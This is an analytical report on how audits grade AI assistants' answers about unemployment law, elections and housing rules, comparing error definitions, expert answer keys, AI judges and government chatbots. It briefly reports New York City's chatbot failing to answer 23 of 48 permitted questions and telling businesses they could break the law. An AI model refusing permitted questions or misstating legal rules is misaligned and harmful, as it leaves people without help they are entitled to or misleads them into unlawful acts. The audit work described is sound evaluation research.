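STARA's score of 92 and Lexis+ AI's 64 are not directly comparable, because the reviewers corrected the answer key only for STARA. They checked the commercial tools' apparently false "yes" answers on just three types of question. Three of Lexis+ AI's 8 such answers were right, as were 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 and 7 of STARA's 9. Checking all 596 of Westlaw AI's apparently false "yes" answers would have taken far more work.

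Regrading all three tools with the corrected key would very likely leave STARA first, but it could change the order of the two commercial tools. Each correction changes the right answer from "no" to "yes", which raises the score of a tool that answered "yes" and lowers the score of one that answered "no". Westlaw AI, which often answered "yes", could gain up to about eight points. Lexis+ AI could lose as many if it had answered "no" to all 135 corrected questions, but it would probably lose less because its false "yes" answers overlapped substantially with STARA's.

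STARA's 92 percent accuracy may be a little too high. The reviewers looked for mistakes in the key where STARA's answers differed from it, and correcting those mistakes could only raise STARA's score. They did not systematically recheck cases where both answers were "no". If 30 of those answers should have been "yes", STARA's accuracy would fall by nearly two percentage points.

Some of the remaining errors came from vague questions. STARA reported that Michigan calculates benefits from a person's average weekly wage after tax, but that rule covers only benefit years that began before October 2000. The expired rule is still in the published code, and the question did not specify whether expired provisions counted. Adding "for a claim filed today" would have made clear that they did not.

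Other errors arose because STARA searched only statutes, whereas the Department also counted regulations and official interpretations. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for example, the rule that lets some people look only for part-time work is in regulations or policy documents. Afane and colleagues reasonably argue that a "no" from STARA in such a case does not show poor legal reasoning. An audit of assistants should still count it as an error, because a claimant needs to know the rule the unemployment office will apply, wherever it is written.

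### Checking the key with two experts

The usual safeguard is double verification, in which two experts answer every question separately, cite their sources, and compare answers only after both have finished. They discuss any disagreements, and a third expert decides those that remain. Experts should return to the law rather than take a vote, since the one who noticed an exception may be outnumbered. If two readings of the law remain defensible, the auditor can accept both or, as with the invented households, count as errors only the replies that are wrong under both. If the experts can't agree on which readings are defensible, the auditor should drop the question from the main error rate.

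The simplest measure of agreement is the share of questions on which the two experts gave the same answer. It can be flattering when nearly all the answers are "yes", because two people who answered "yes" almost automatically would usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

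Suppose two experts agree on 86 of 100 questions, and each answers "yes" to 50. They would agree on 50 percent by chance, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.72. If each had answered "yes" to 90, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, and kappa would be only 0.22. The experts disagreed on 14 questions in both cases, so the auditor should publish the plain percentage next to kappa. When reference answers have several required facts, measuring agreement on each fact is more informative, because two experts may agree that registration is open but disagree about which cards are accepted.

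High agreement between experts does not prove that the answer key is right. Two experts who both consulted the Commission's February page could have agreed on the wrong Nevada deadline. It helps if one expert starts from the statute and the other from the election office.

Independent searches also allow a rough estimate of how many items both missed. The Department's lawyers found 10 states with laws on self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. STARA found 14, including 9 of the Department's 10. If the two searches were independent, STARA found about 90% of all such states, so the true total is about 14/0.9, or between 15 and 16. Together they found 15, so there may be one more. This estimate is probably low, because provisions with unusual wording are hard for both to find.

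Discussion among the experts can improve the answer key, but the auditor should calculate agreement from the answers they gave before they talked. The auditor should also publish the questions dropped because of disagreement, along with the assistant's replies to them. The law is often least clear on these questions, and leaving them out without saying so would make the test easier than the situations people face.

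## Grading an answer, and why election audits report different error rates

An auditor grades a reply by comparing it with a reference answer that states the correct rule. The reply may run to several paragraphs, give the right deadline, omit the identity card requirement and link to an obscure website, so the auditor has to decide which faults make it wrong. The teams that audited assistants before the 2026 midterms decided this differently, and their published failure rates range from about 5 to 90 percent.

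### Kinds of fault, and what they cost the voter

An answer is false if it contradicts the rule. When de la Fuente and colleagues tested Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's chatbot, it twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late. Other replies in their study suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, although doing so can be a crime in some states.

An outdated answer is one that used to be true. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot does not match the one on file can fix the problem after Election Day. State law used to allow five business days for this in federal elections, but for 2026 it allowed five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the old deadline in at least one language. By a simple count of days, the new period ended on Sunday, November 8, and the old one would have run until Tuesday. If a voter had relied on the old deadline and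 waited until Monday to call the county, their ballot would not have been counted.

An incomplete answer is accurate but leaves out something the voter needs. For example, a reply about voter identification may not say that people without it can cast a provisional ballot. The number of answers marked incomplete depends on which facts the auditor requires. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 replies explained this. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 replies mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. An auditor who required every answer about mail ballots to mention the digits would fail 27 of the 36 replies for that reason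 alone.

A badly sourced answer relies on a page that does not contain the claim, no longer exists or is untrustworthy. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, an audit for The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that ChatGPT placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com. The site's owner told them, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." The owner has since corrected the page, so an answer citing it could now be correct but would still be badly sourced.

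Graders can also misjudge a source. In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its data. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), the firm's numbers had appeared in AI answers about 15 races. But The New York Times and other outlets had also included the polls in their collections, so a careful grader would probably have accepted them a week before the admission.

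The word "harmful" describes the consequence of a mistake, and any of these faults can be harmful or harmless. A voter who relied on the outdated Arizona deadline could lose their vote. For Pennsylvania, all six models warned in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot just because its envelope had a wrong or missing date. A 2025 court ruling had ended that practice, but a voter who heeds the warning dates the envelope and loses nothing. The Minnesota error falls in between. Models often wrote that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 any adult citizen can be the witness. Most voters could satisfy the old rule, but one who knew nobody eligible under it might give up.

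It is therefore better to give each reply two grades, one for the fault and one for the worst likely consequence to the person described in the reference answer. Three levels of consequence are probably enough: a lost vote, a wasted trip or needless paperwork, and no harm. A grader who can give only one grade will treat the Arizona and Pennsylvania replies as equally bad.

### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's ten-state study

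De la Fuente and colleagues at the institute carried out the most thoroughly documented of the 2026 audits. They asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 replies. The states, chosen partly as difficult cases, were Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ordinary, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" The other five were leading questions about fraud and other controversies.

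The researchers tested each company's free versions. They reached five models through an API, with web search available and the location set to the relevant state. Meta offers no comparable API, so they typed the questions into its chatbot by hand from new accounts, which makes Meta's results harder to compare with the others.

For every ordinary question, they first wrote a full answer from official sources, with deadlines, exceptions and expected changes in the law. They then gave each reply one of four codes:

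- accurate, specific and clear
- ambiguous or incomplete, with a correct core
- outdated
- inaccurate for some other reason

A fifth code covered replies that declined to answer. Since each reply got only one code, a reply that was both outdated and incomplete counted once.

Of the 900 English replies to ordinary questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete, about 16 percent incomplete, 6 percent outdated and 6 percent inaccurate (the total is 99 because of rounding). A journalist could accurately report an error rate of 6 percent by counting only the inaccurate replies, 12 percent by adding the outdated ones, or 29 percent by adding the incomplete ones as well.

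None of these rates measures harmful errors. The researchers write that the 12 percent could mislead people and affect their ability to vote, and they describe the incomplete replies more mildly, as lacking useful information. But by their own definition, a voter who follows an incomplete reply could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected, so all 29 percent could lose someone a vote. The 12 percent also includes replies like the Pennsylvania warning, which would rarely lead to a lost vote. Measuring the rate of harmful errors would require a separate grade for each reply's consequences.

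The table shows the share of replies to ordinary questions that were accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops the study reports.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% |
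| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Each English figure comes from 150 replies. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a rate p based on n replies is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-5.5 fell short in 16 of its 150 English replies, or 10.7 percent, with an interval from 5.7 to 15.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short in 54, or 36 percent, with an interval from 28.3 to 43.7 percent. The two intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grok fell short in 51 replies and DeepSeek in 56, but a gap of five replies is too small to rank those two or to place Claude between them.

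These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because seven of the questions recur in every state and a model may make the same mistake in several. They also don't account for errors in coding the replies. If a second analyst had judged ten of Claude's faulty replies to be complete, its rate of faulty replies would have fallen from 36 to 29 percent.

Which state looks best also depends on the kind of fault counted. Pennsylvania had the highest share of accurate and complete replies, but 16 percent of its replies were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 7 percent for Georgia and 28 percent for Ohio, the worst state.

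Comparing models within a state can suggest why they make errors. In Arizona, no model got more than 70 percent of its replies fully right, and the gap between the best and the worst was only 23 points. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the current rules were hard for any model to find. Scores ranged from 30 to 83 percent in Ohio and from 27 to 87 percent in North Carolina, so some models evidently had access to good information there. Improving official web pages might therefore help more in Arizona than in Ohio, where the problem lies more with the weaker models.

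### The drop in Spanish

The share of accurate and complete replies was 16 points lower in Spanish than in English. Most of the gap came from omissions. Incomplete replies rose from about 17 percent in English to 27 percent in Spanish. Outdated or inaccurate replies rose from 12 to 18 percent, so a Spanish speaker was 50 percent more likely to receive one.

One of the largest gaps between English and Spanish replies was on the simplest question, "Can I vote by mail in [state]?" Replies were complete 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent in Spanish. Some Spanish replies confused polling places with county election offices, apparently because the models translated the terms literally. The Spanish replies were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

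The drop varied by model. GPT-5.5 lost seven points, a net difference of 11 replies out of 150, while Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini each lost more than 20. Gemini was close to GPT-5.5 in English but far behind it in Spanish, so an audit in English alone would have shown little difference between the two.

The graders also rechecked 300 replies in which the English and Spanish codes differed most, to confirm that the differences were real. Such a check tends to remove false gaps but miss real ones, since nobody rechecked pairs with matching codes. If the check biased the result at all, it probably made the 16-point gap too small.

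### Citations and cost

Government sites supplied 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38 percent of Gemini's, yet these two models gave the best answers in English. A high share of official links is therefore not a good substitute for checking the facts. Having no links at all was a much worse sign, since only about a third of such replies were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. The model had most likely answered from its training data without searching, so a reply's log should record whether the model searched.

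The evidence from De la Fuente and colleagues does not support their conclusion that voters who do not pay for a subscription are more likely to get incomplete guidance. Across the five models they tested through the API, the more expensive ones gave more complete answers. GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents per reply and DeepSeek 1.7 cents. But these are the prices developers pay, which are a poor guide to what voters pay. The researchers had deliberately chosen versions that consumers could use free, including GPT-5.5.

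### Wrong answers and missing answers

The error rate in the Washington Post's audit depends greatly on whether it counts guides that named no congressional district. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every U.S. county, and checked more than 3,000 guides. Of these, 48 percent did not say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that did, 22 percent named the wrong one.

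Out of every 100 guides, 48 gave no district, about 41 gave the right one and about 11 gave the wrong one. The error rate is 11 percent of all guides, or 22 percent of those that named a district. About 59 percent of all guides failed to give the voter the right district. Wilkins called the 48 percent an "error rate", although those guides omitted the district rather than getting it wrong.

Counting only false statements also affects the ranking, because it favors chatbots that seldom answer. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they seldom named one.

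A wrong district is also less harmful than a wrong deadline. The voter may study candidates who are not on the ballot, but would still receive the correct ballot at the polls. For example, AI Mode told a Maryland resident about Steny Hoyer's race for reelection when Hoyer was retiring. Some guides had more basic faults. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

### Broad and narrow definitions of failure

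Forum AI published the highest failure rate. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other news. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90 percent of answers about the midterms got a fact wrong, obviously favored one political side, or cited a news outlet controlled by a foreign government.

Factual errors account for less than half of that 90 percent. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained one, so at least 54 percent must have failed only on political lean or sources.

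Forum AI also counts factual errors about much more than voting rules. Its examples include an exaggerated claim about the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums and two quotations that Claude attributed to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, instead of Adelita Grijalva. Neither of these mistakes would stop anyone from voting.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how chatbots handle conspiracy theories about elections and found that every chatbot disputed every theory. The researchers posed as people who sympathized with the theories, used questions that users had asked on the social network X, and repeatedly challenged the chatbots' replies. Lawrence Norden, the center's vice president for elections, described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the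 2026 US Midterms*.

Even so, half of the replies contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. About a third had a factual error and about a third had a broken link or misleading citation, so roughly one in six must have had both. Norden said that many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A dead link doesn't help a voter, but the claim it once supported may still be true. Auditors should therefore separate dead links from citations that never supported the claim.

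Norden pointed out that the study did not examine questions about how or where to vote. Its one-in-three error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often AI assistants get those questions wrong.

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a much larger audit from Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. By late October, Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers about 63 competitive races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions were popular Google autocomplete searches, used word for word, so they are probably closer to what people type than questions written by researchers.

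Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in an October sample stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. Only 5.9 percent could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and likely winners, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent had either a clear error or a misleading claim. Publishing all four rates with their definitions is good practice. The 5.9 percent is the closest figure in any of these audits to a rate of harmful errors.

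| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June, English | Voting rules in ten states | Inaccurate | 6% |
| | | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| | | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Gardner, October | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| | | Could mislead a voter about when or how to vote | 5.9% |
| | All election questions | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
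| Forum AI, May | Election news and politics | At least one factual error | 36% |
| | | Factual error, partisan lean or bad source | 90% |
| Brennan Center, August, in Hendrix | Conspiracy theories | Factual error | about 33% |
| | | Factual error or bad citation | 50% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | Voter guides by address | Wrong House district | 11% |
| | | Wrong or missing House district | 59% |

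The months for Forum AI and the Brennan Center are those of publication.

### What remains after matching the definitions

Some of the contradictions disappear once the definitions match. De la Fuente and colleagues' 29 percent includes incomplete answers. Without them, it is 12 percent, about two points below Gardner's 13.9. De la Fuente and colleagues also treated every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading, whereas Gardner separately counted the answers that could make a voter do the wrong thing. This could explain why their figure is 12 percent and Gardner's is 5.9.

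The close match between 12 and 13.9 percent may still be partly luck. The two audits took place four months apart and covered different sets of states and products. Only Gardner's included Google's AI Overviews, Copilot and Perplexity, and only the other included Grok, DeepSeek and Muse Spark.

Changing the definition of an error can also make a reassuring result look bad, because a list can leave out half the candidates without containing a false name. States United found no factual errors in one round, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time, according to CyberScoop.

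The audits' rankings of products are more consistent than their error rates. Forum AI found factual errors in about 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers on all topics, 25 percent of Gemini's, 41 percent of Claude's and 43 percent of Grok's. De la Fuente and colleagues also ranked OpenAI's model first and Google's second, with Claude and Grok well behind and close together. In Gardner's October sample, a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. All three teams found OpenAI's product more reliable than Anthropic's despite using different questions and definitions, so that ranking is better supported than any single error rate.

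A large gap remains between the two audits' error rates. Forum AI found a factual error in 36 percent of answers about elections, while Gardner reports a clear one in 5.1 percent. Both counted answers with at least one error, and both covered candidates and politics as well as voting rules. The mix of products does not fully explain the gap. Gardner attributes three-quarters of the clear errors to Claude and Copilot. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, those two would have an average error rate of about 13 percent, still far below the 41 percent Forum AI found for Claude.

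Answer length may matter more. Suppose each factual claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. An answer with five claims then has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has about a 33 percent chance. Questions that call for long explanations of the news will therefore produce more faulty answers than "when is the voter registration deadline", even if the model is equally accurate on each claim. This could also help explain what Forum AI called one of its "sharpest findings", that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried errors. An auditor can reduce the problem by grading only the claims the reference answer requires, or by reporting errors per claim as well as per answer.

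The word "clear" may also explain part of the gap, since Gardner's graders may not have counted minor errors that Forum AI's graders did. The two teams could check this by grading a few hundred of each other's answers.

Results on false claims differ less than they seem to. The chatbots the Brennan Center tested disputed every conspiracy theory, while the models de la Fuente and colleagues tested refuted only 91 percent of the leading questions in English and 89 percent in Spanish. But those models endorsed a false claim in only 4 of 300 English replies and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the other questions they didn't refute got an ambiguous reply, and some contained little to refute. One cited illegal ballot harvesting that really happened in a 2018 congressional race and asked why North Carolina still allows voting by mail.

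The rankings also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. By June, de la Fuente and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as those companies' default models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since then. A company may keep an older model in its free app for a while, so testers can be sure which model a voter was using only from the version shown in the app on the day of the test. Gardner and the Post report results for products such as Copilot and AI Mode, which makes it harder to tell which of their results are out of date.

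### What the companies replied

In response to Forum AI's results, Anthropic asked to review the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The request is reasonable because Forum AI keeps its questions secret, but the statement about training does not address the factual errors. The other three companies did not comment to Bloomberg, whose report The Star carried.

In reply to the Post, the companies mostly described their safeguards. Google said its systems automatically check claims in AI Mode against trusted data. OpenAI said ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can judge them. Seeing the source is little help to the voter in Burke County, because the page ChatGPT cited contained the same mistake. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and had temporarily stopped Alexa from making voter guides.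 None of the statements Schaul and Duncan quote disputes their counts.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed to new partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their June test may not fully reflect the partnerships. Anthropic's statement referred to conversations on Claude.ai, so even a test run now could miss the improvement if it used the API. The Post's audit, which is better evidence on this point, found serious errors after both companies had announced the partnerships. Most of the errors concerned districts and candidates, not how to vote.

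### People and models as graders

Human graders can weigh a reply's wording and imagine what a voter would do next, but they are slow and they disagree. In the AI Democracy Projects' 2024 test, the error rate would have been 12 percentage points higher if one rater, rather than a majority, had been enough to mark a reply inaccurate. An auditor has to decide before grading how many raters must call a reply inaccurate for it to count as an error.

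De la Fuente and colleagues combined the two kinds of grader for the ordinary questions. A language model compared each reply with the reference answer and listed possible omissions and errors, and then seven analysts assigned the codes. This saves time, but analysts who start from a list may look hard at the flagged passages and skim the rest. Analysts later reviewed 300 replies independently and compared their codes with the original ones. The researchers do not report the rate of agreement, but they say the middle categories left more room for judgment than plain factual errors, so the 29 percent is probably less stable than the 6 percent.

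For the leading questions, a language model coded all 600 replies, and analysts checked a 5 percent sample, or 30 replies. They judged the model to be between 92 and 100 percent accurate. Even if the model had made no mistakes in those 30, its true error rate could be as high as 10 percent by the rule of three. The sample is also too small to show much about how well the model coded the most serious failure, endorsing a false claim. Only 11 of the 600 replies were coded that way, so a random sample of 30 would probably contain one or none.

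Forum AI relied on language models throughout. It asked former officials, economists, journalists and other experts to define a good answer, and then adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time. That sounds high, but it does not show how far the published error rates are from the truth. If f is the share of good answers that the judge wrongly fails and m is the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes, then

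true error rate = (reported error rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

If f and m are both 14 percent, a reported rate of 36 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 31 percent. If f is 3 percent and m is 25 percent, the true rate is about 46 percent. Both judges would agree with the experts 86 or 87 percent of the time, but the first would overstate the error rate and the second would understate it. The first pair of values cannot be right for ChatGPT, because a judge that wrongly failed 14 percent of good answers would not have reported an error rate as low as 9 percent. An auditor who uses an AI judge should therefore publish f and m separately for each kind of fault and each product.

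Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because a program can score them without judgment. But they are easier than the questions voters ask, which don't come with four options to choose from. The best chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered over 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about that day's news correctly, and their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percent when they had to answer in their own words.

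A sound compromise is to let a model grade everything and have people check both the failures and a random sample of the passes. Suppose the model fails 150 of 1,000 answers. People review all 150 and confirm 120 errors. They also review 100 of the 850 answers that passed, without seeing the model's comments, and find 4 errors. That rate implies 34 errors among all 850, so the estimated total is 154 errors, or 15.4 percent. Because the sample is small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 200.

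Checking only the failures would have produced an error rate of 12 percent and missed the 34 errors that the judge passed. Those may well be the worst errors for voters, since a wrong answer that passes a check against the reference answer is likely to mislead someone who has never seen the rule. Reviewers of the passed answers should therefore also grade the consequences of each error. They should sample more heavily from questions about deadlines and required documents, provided they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

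## General information and advice on a person's own case

Grading a reply against a reference answer assumes that the assistant should have answered. Some people dispute this for legal and benefits questions. They think an assistant should explain the rules but let a lawyer or caseworker say how the rules apply to a particular person. An auditor who agrees will mark some true replies as failures.

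Suppose a state requires a landlord to give 14 days' written notice before suing over unpaid rent, counted from the day after the tenant receives the notice. On June 3, a tenant receives a notice to pay or leave by June 14. The tenant could ask an assistant what the notice period is, whether this notice is valid, or whether to move out.

The notice period is general information, because it is the same for every tenant in the state who owes rent. To say whether the notice is valid, the assistant has to apply the rule to the tenant's facts. The 14-day period runs until June 17, so the notice's June 14 deadline is three days too early. Other facts could matter, such as a longer notice period in the lease. Whether to move out depends on judgment as well as law. A tenant who can pay may have no reason to leave. One who can't may gain only a couple of weeks from the mistake, because the landlord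 can correct the notice and serve it again.

Lawyers generally regard telling this tenant that the notice is invalid, or recommending that they stay, as legal advice. But general information can come close to advice. "A notice that gives you fewer than 14 days is invalid" is general information, and a tenant who reads it only has to count the days to see whether it applies to their notice.

### Where librarians, courts and benefits agencies draw the line

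Library guidelines generally let reference staff find the eviction law, show the tenant how to use it and suggest a guide written for the public. Staff should not interpret the law for the tenant's own case, because few librarians have legal training and a public desk is a poor place to collect the facts. By these standards, a librarian who finds the statute and refers the tenant to legal aid has handled the question about the notice well, even though the tenant leaves without a yes-or-no answer.

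Laws against practicing law without a license make a similar distinction and set penalties for violations. Courts in many states treat applying the law to a particular person's situation as legal practice, but anyone may publish a general guide to eviction. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, traces how Illinois got its rules. In 1841 the state's supreme court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, reasoning that the law protected clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A 1917 law then banned corporations from providing legal services to customers. By then corporations had begun to compete with lawyers, so protecting clients was probably not the only motive. Other states were once less strict. New Hampshire, for example, gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law in 1842.

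The Social Security Act of 1935 let states choose who ran their unemployment insurance programs, and reports of late payments and political appointees soon followed. In 1939 Congress introduced civil-service rules that required states to hire on merit, so that competent people would run these complicated programs and keep their jobs after an election. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, explain that federal guidance from 2021 still reserves some tasks for these employees, including advising claimants about their eligibility "based on his or her specific circumstances". Other staff, or a chatbot, may give out general information.

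But the federal guidance is inconsistent. A 2012 handbook accepts that some states let computers decide simple issues, provided the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Under that test, a computer could tell the tenant that June 14 is too early, but not whether to move out.

Reading the line between information and advice too strictly can also hurt applicants. New York State makes local social services districts solely responsible for deciding who is eligible for services. City officials cited this rule to explain why the childcare application on the MyCity website did not check a child's age or the household's income, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). By October 2025, people had submitted 140,760 applications through the site, and 46 percent were ineligible. The auditors argued that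 the rule does not forbid warning applicants that they may be ineligible, because a warning does not decide eligibility. They are probably right, but the officials also had a point, because the limits have exceptions, for example for children with special needs, and a warning that omitted them could discourage a family that qualifies.

### The audit of state unemployment chatbots

Ho and colleagues searched state websites for chatbots that answer questions about unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own. They found chatbots in 25 states and ran tests in August 2024 and July 2025. Most offered menus or matched a typed question to a prewritten answer. Five, in Florida, Indiana, Michigan, Mississippi and South Dakota, appeared to generate replies with a language model.

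Each chatbot got three questions. A reply counted as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did. The split between the two types of chatbot comes from the state-by-state results in the article's appendix.

| Question | Helpful replies, all 25 | Generative (5) | Other (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| What documents do I need to file? | 8 | 5 | 3 |
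| Am I eligible if I quit my job due to health issues? | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Officials had praised some of the chatbots that did badly. Georgia's chatbot supposedly identified requests correctly 99 percent of the time, but it could not list the documents a claimant needs. New York's had won an innovation award but answered none of the questions. New Jersey's answered the question about documents by saying that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which could make a claimant think there was nothing left to apply for.

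The researchers then asked the five generative chatbots eleven harder questions and checked the replies against official sources, such as the states' handbooks for claimants.

| State | Correct | Wrong | Unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

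Some of the wrong replies stated the rule correctly but misapplied it. Florida's chatbot correctly explained that total earnings must be at least 1.5 times the earnings in the claimant's best quarter. It then told a claimant with $7,000 in total and $3,000 in the best quarter that $7,000 was not enough, although the threshold was $4,500. Michigan's chatbot, when asked about the base period (the 12 months of past earnings that count toward eligibility), correctly defined it as the first four of the last five completed quarters. It listed the right five quarters but then picked the last four.

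The appendix prints ten of the eleven questions. Three gave earnings or dates and required the chatbot to apply a rule. These produced three wrong answers in 15 replies, while the other seven questions produced two in 35 replies. The numbers are too small to prove that applying rules is harder for these chatbots than stating them, but Florida's and Michigan's replies suggest that it can be.

Mississippi's chatbot made the reverse mistake. It said that a claimant must have earned $780 over the whole base period, but the state requires that much in the best quarter. Its reply about the claimant with $7,000 was still correct, because that person meets either requirement. Someone who earned $300 in each of four quarters would meet the chatbot's requirement but not the state's. An auditor should therefore ask for the rule and also pose a case that depends on it, since either question alone can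 miss an error.

Indiana's chatbot went from general guidance to advising a claimant when it answered the $7,000 question. It listed the earnings requirements and said that the person met the first two. Ho and colleagues conclude that Indiana "seems to have crossed a line", and describe the other states' chatbots as little more than pages of frequently asked questions. That was a fair description in August 2024, when Indiana's was the only generative chatbot they had found. By July 2025, Florida's chatbot was also assessing a claimant's earnings, and it got the answer wrong.

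The article's discussion calls the Indiana chatbot's reply erroneous, but its appendix marks the reply correct, perhaps because they describe different rounds of testing. In 2024 the chatbot said that a claimant needed $2,500 in one quarter, whereas the state's handbook required that amount in the last six months of the base period. Under the handbook's rule, the answer depends on when the person earned the money, so the best reply states the rule and asks for the missing dates. A claimant who earned $3,000, $2,000, $1,000 and $1,000 in successive quarters would fail, while one who earned the same amounts in reverse order would pass.

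### New York City's business chatbot

New York City's chatbot got the rules themselves wrong. The city launched it in fall 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about local regulations. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in early 2024. According to their article, which HackerNoon reposted, they asked whether buildings must accept Section 8 vouchers, federal subsidies that help low-income tenants pay rent, and the chatbot said no. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's website, refusing tenants because of a lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

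The chatbot also said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. According to Ho and colleagues, it told landlords that they could not evict tenants for refusing to pay rent, so its mistakes on housing did not consistently favor one side. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord does not make repairs, the chatbot simply answered no. The reporters then entered the same words twice and got drastically different replies, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

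The city responded with a warning not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The warning would not have solved the problem anyway, because the replies about vouchers, tips and cash misstated general rules and so were wrong even as information.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the chatbot and that the city left it online. In March 2025 the city expanded it to cover government services in general. The Comptroller's auditors later asked it the same question about business trash twice, and it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. The city's technology office claimed accuracy above 95 percent, but the auditors calculated between 84.8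 and 92.7 percent for August 2025 when they divided by the number of questions people had asked.

New York City's chatbot was also too cautious. City staff reviewed 48 questions that it should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including some about childcare. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

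### Should an assistant apply the rules?

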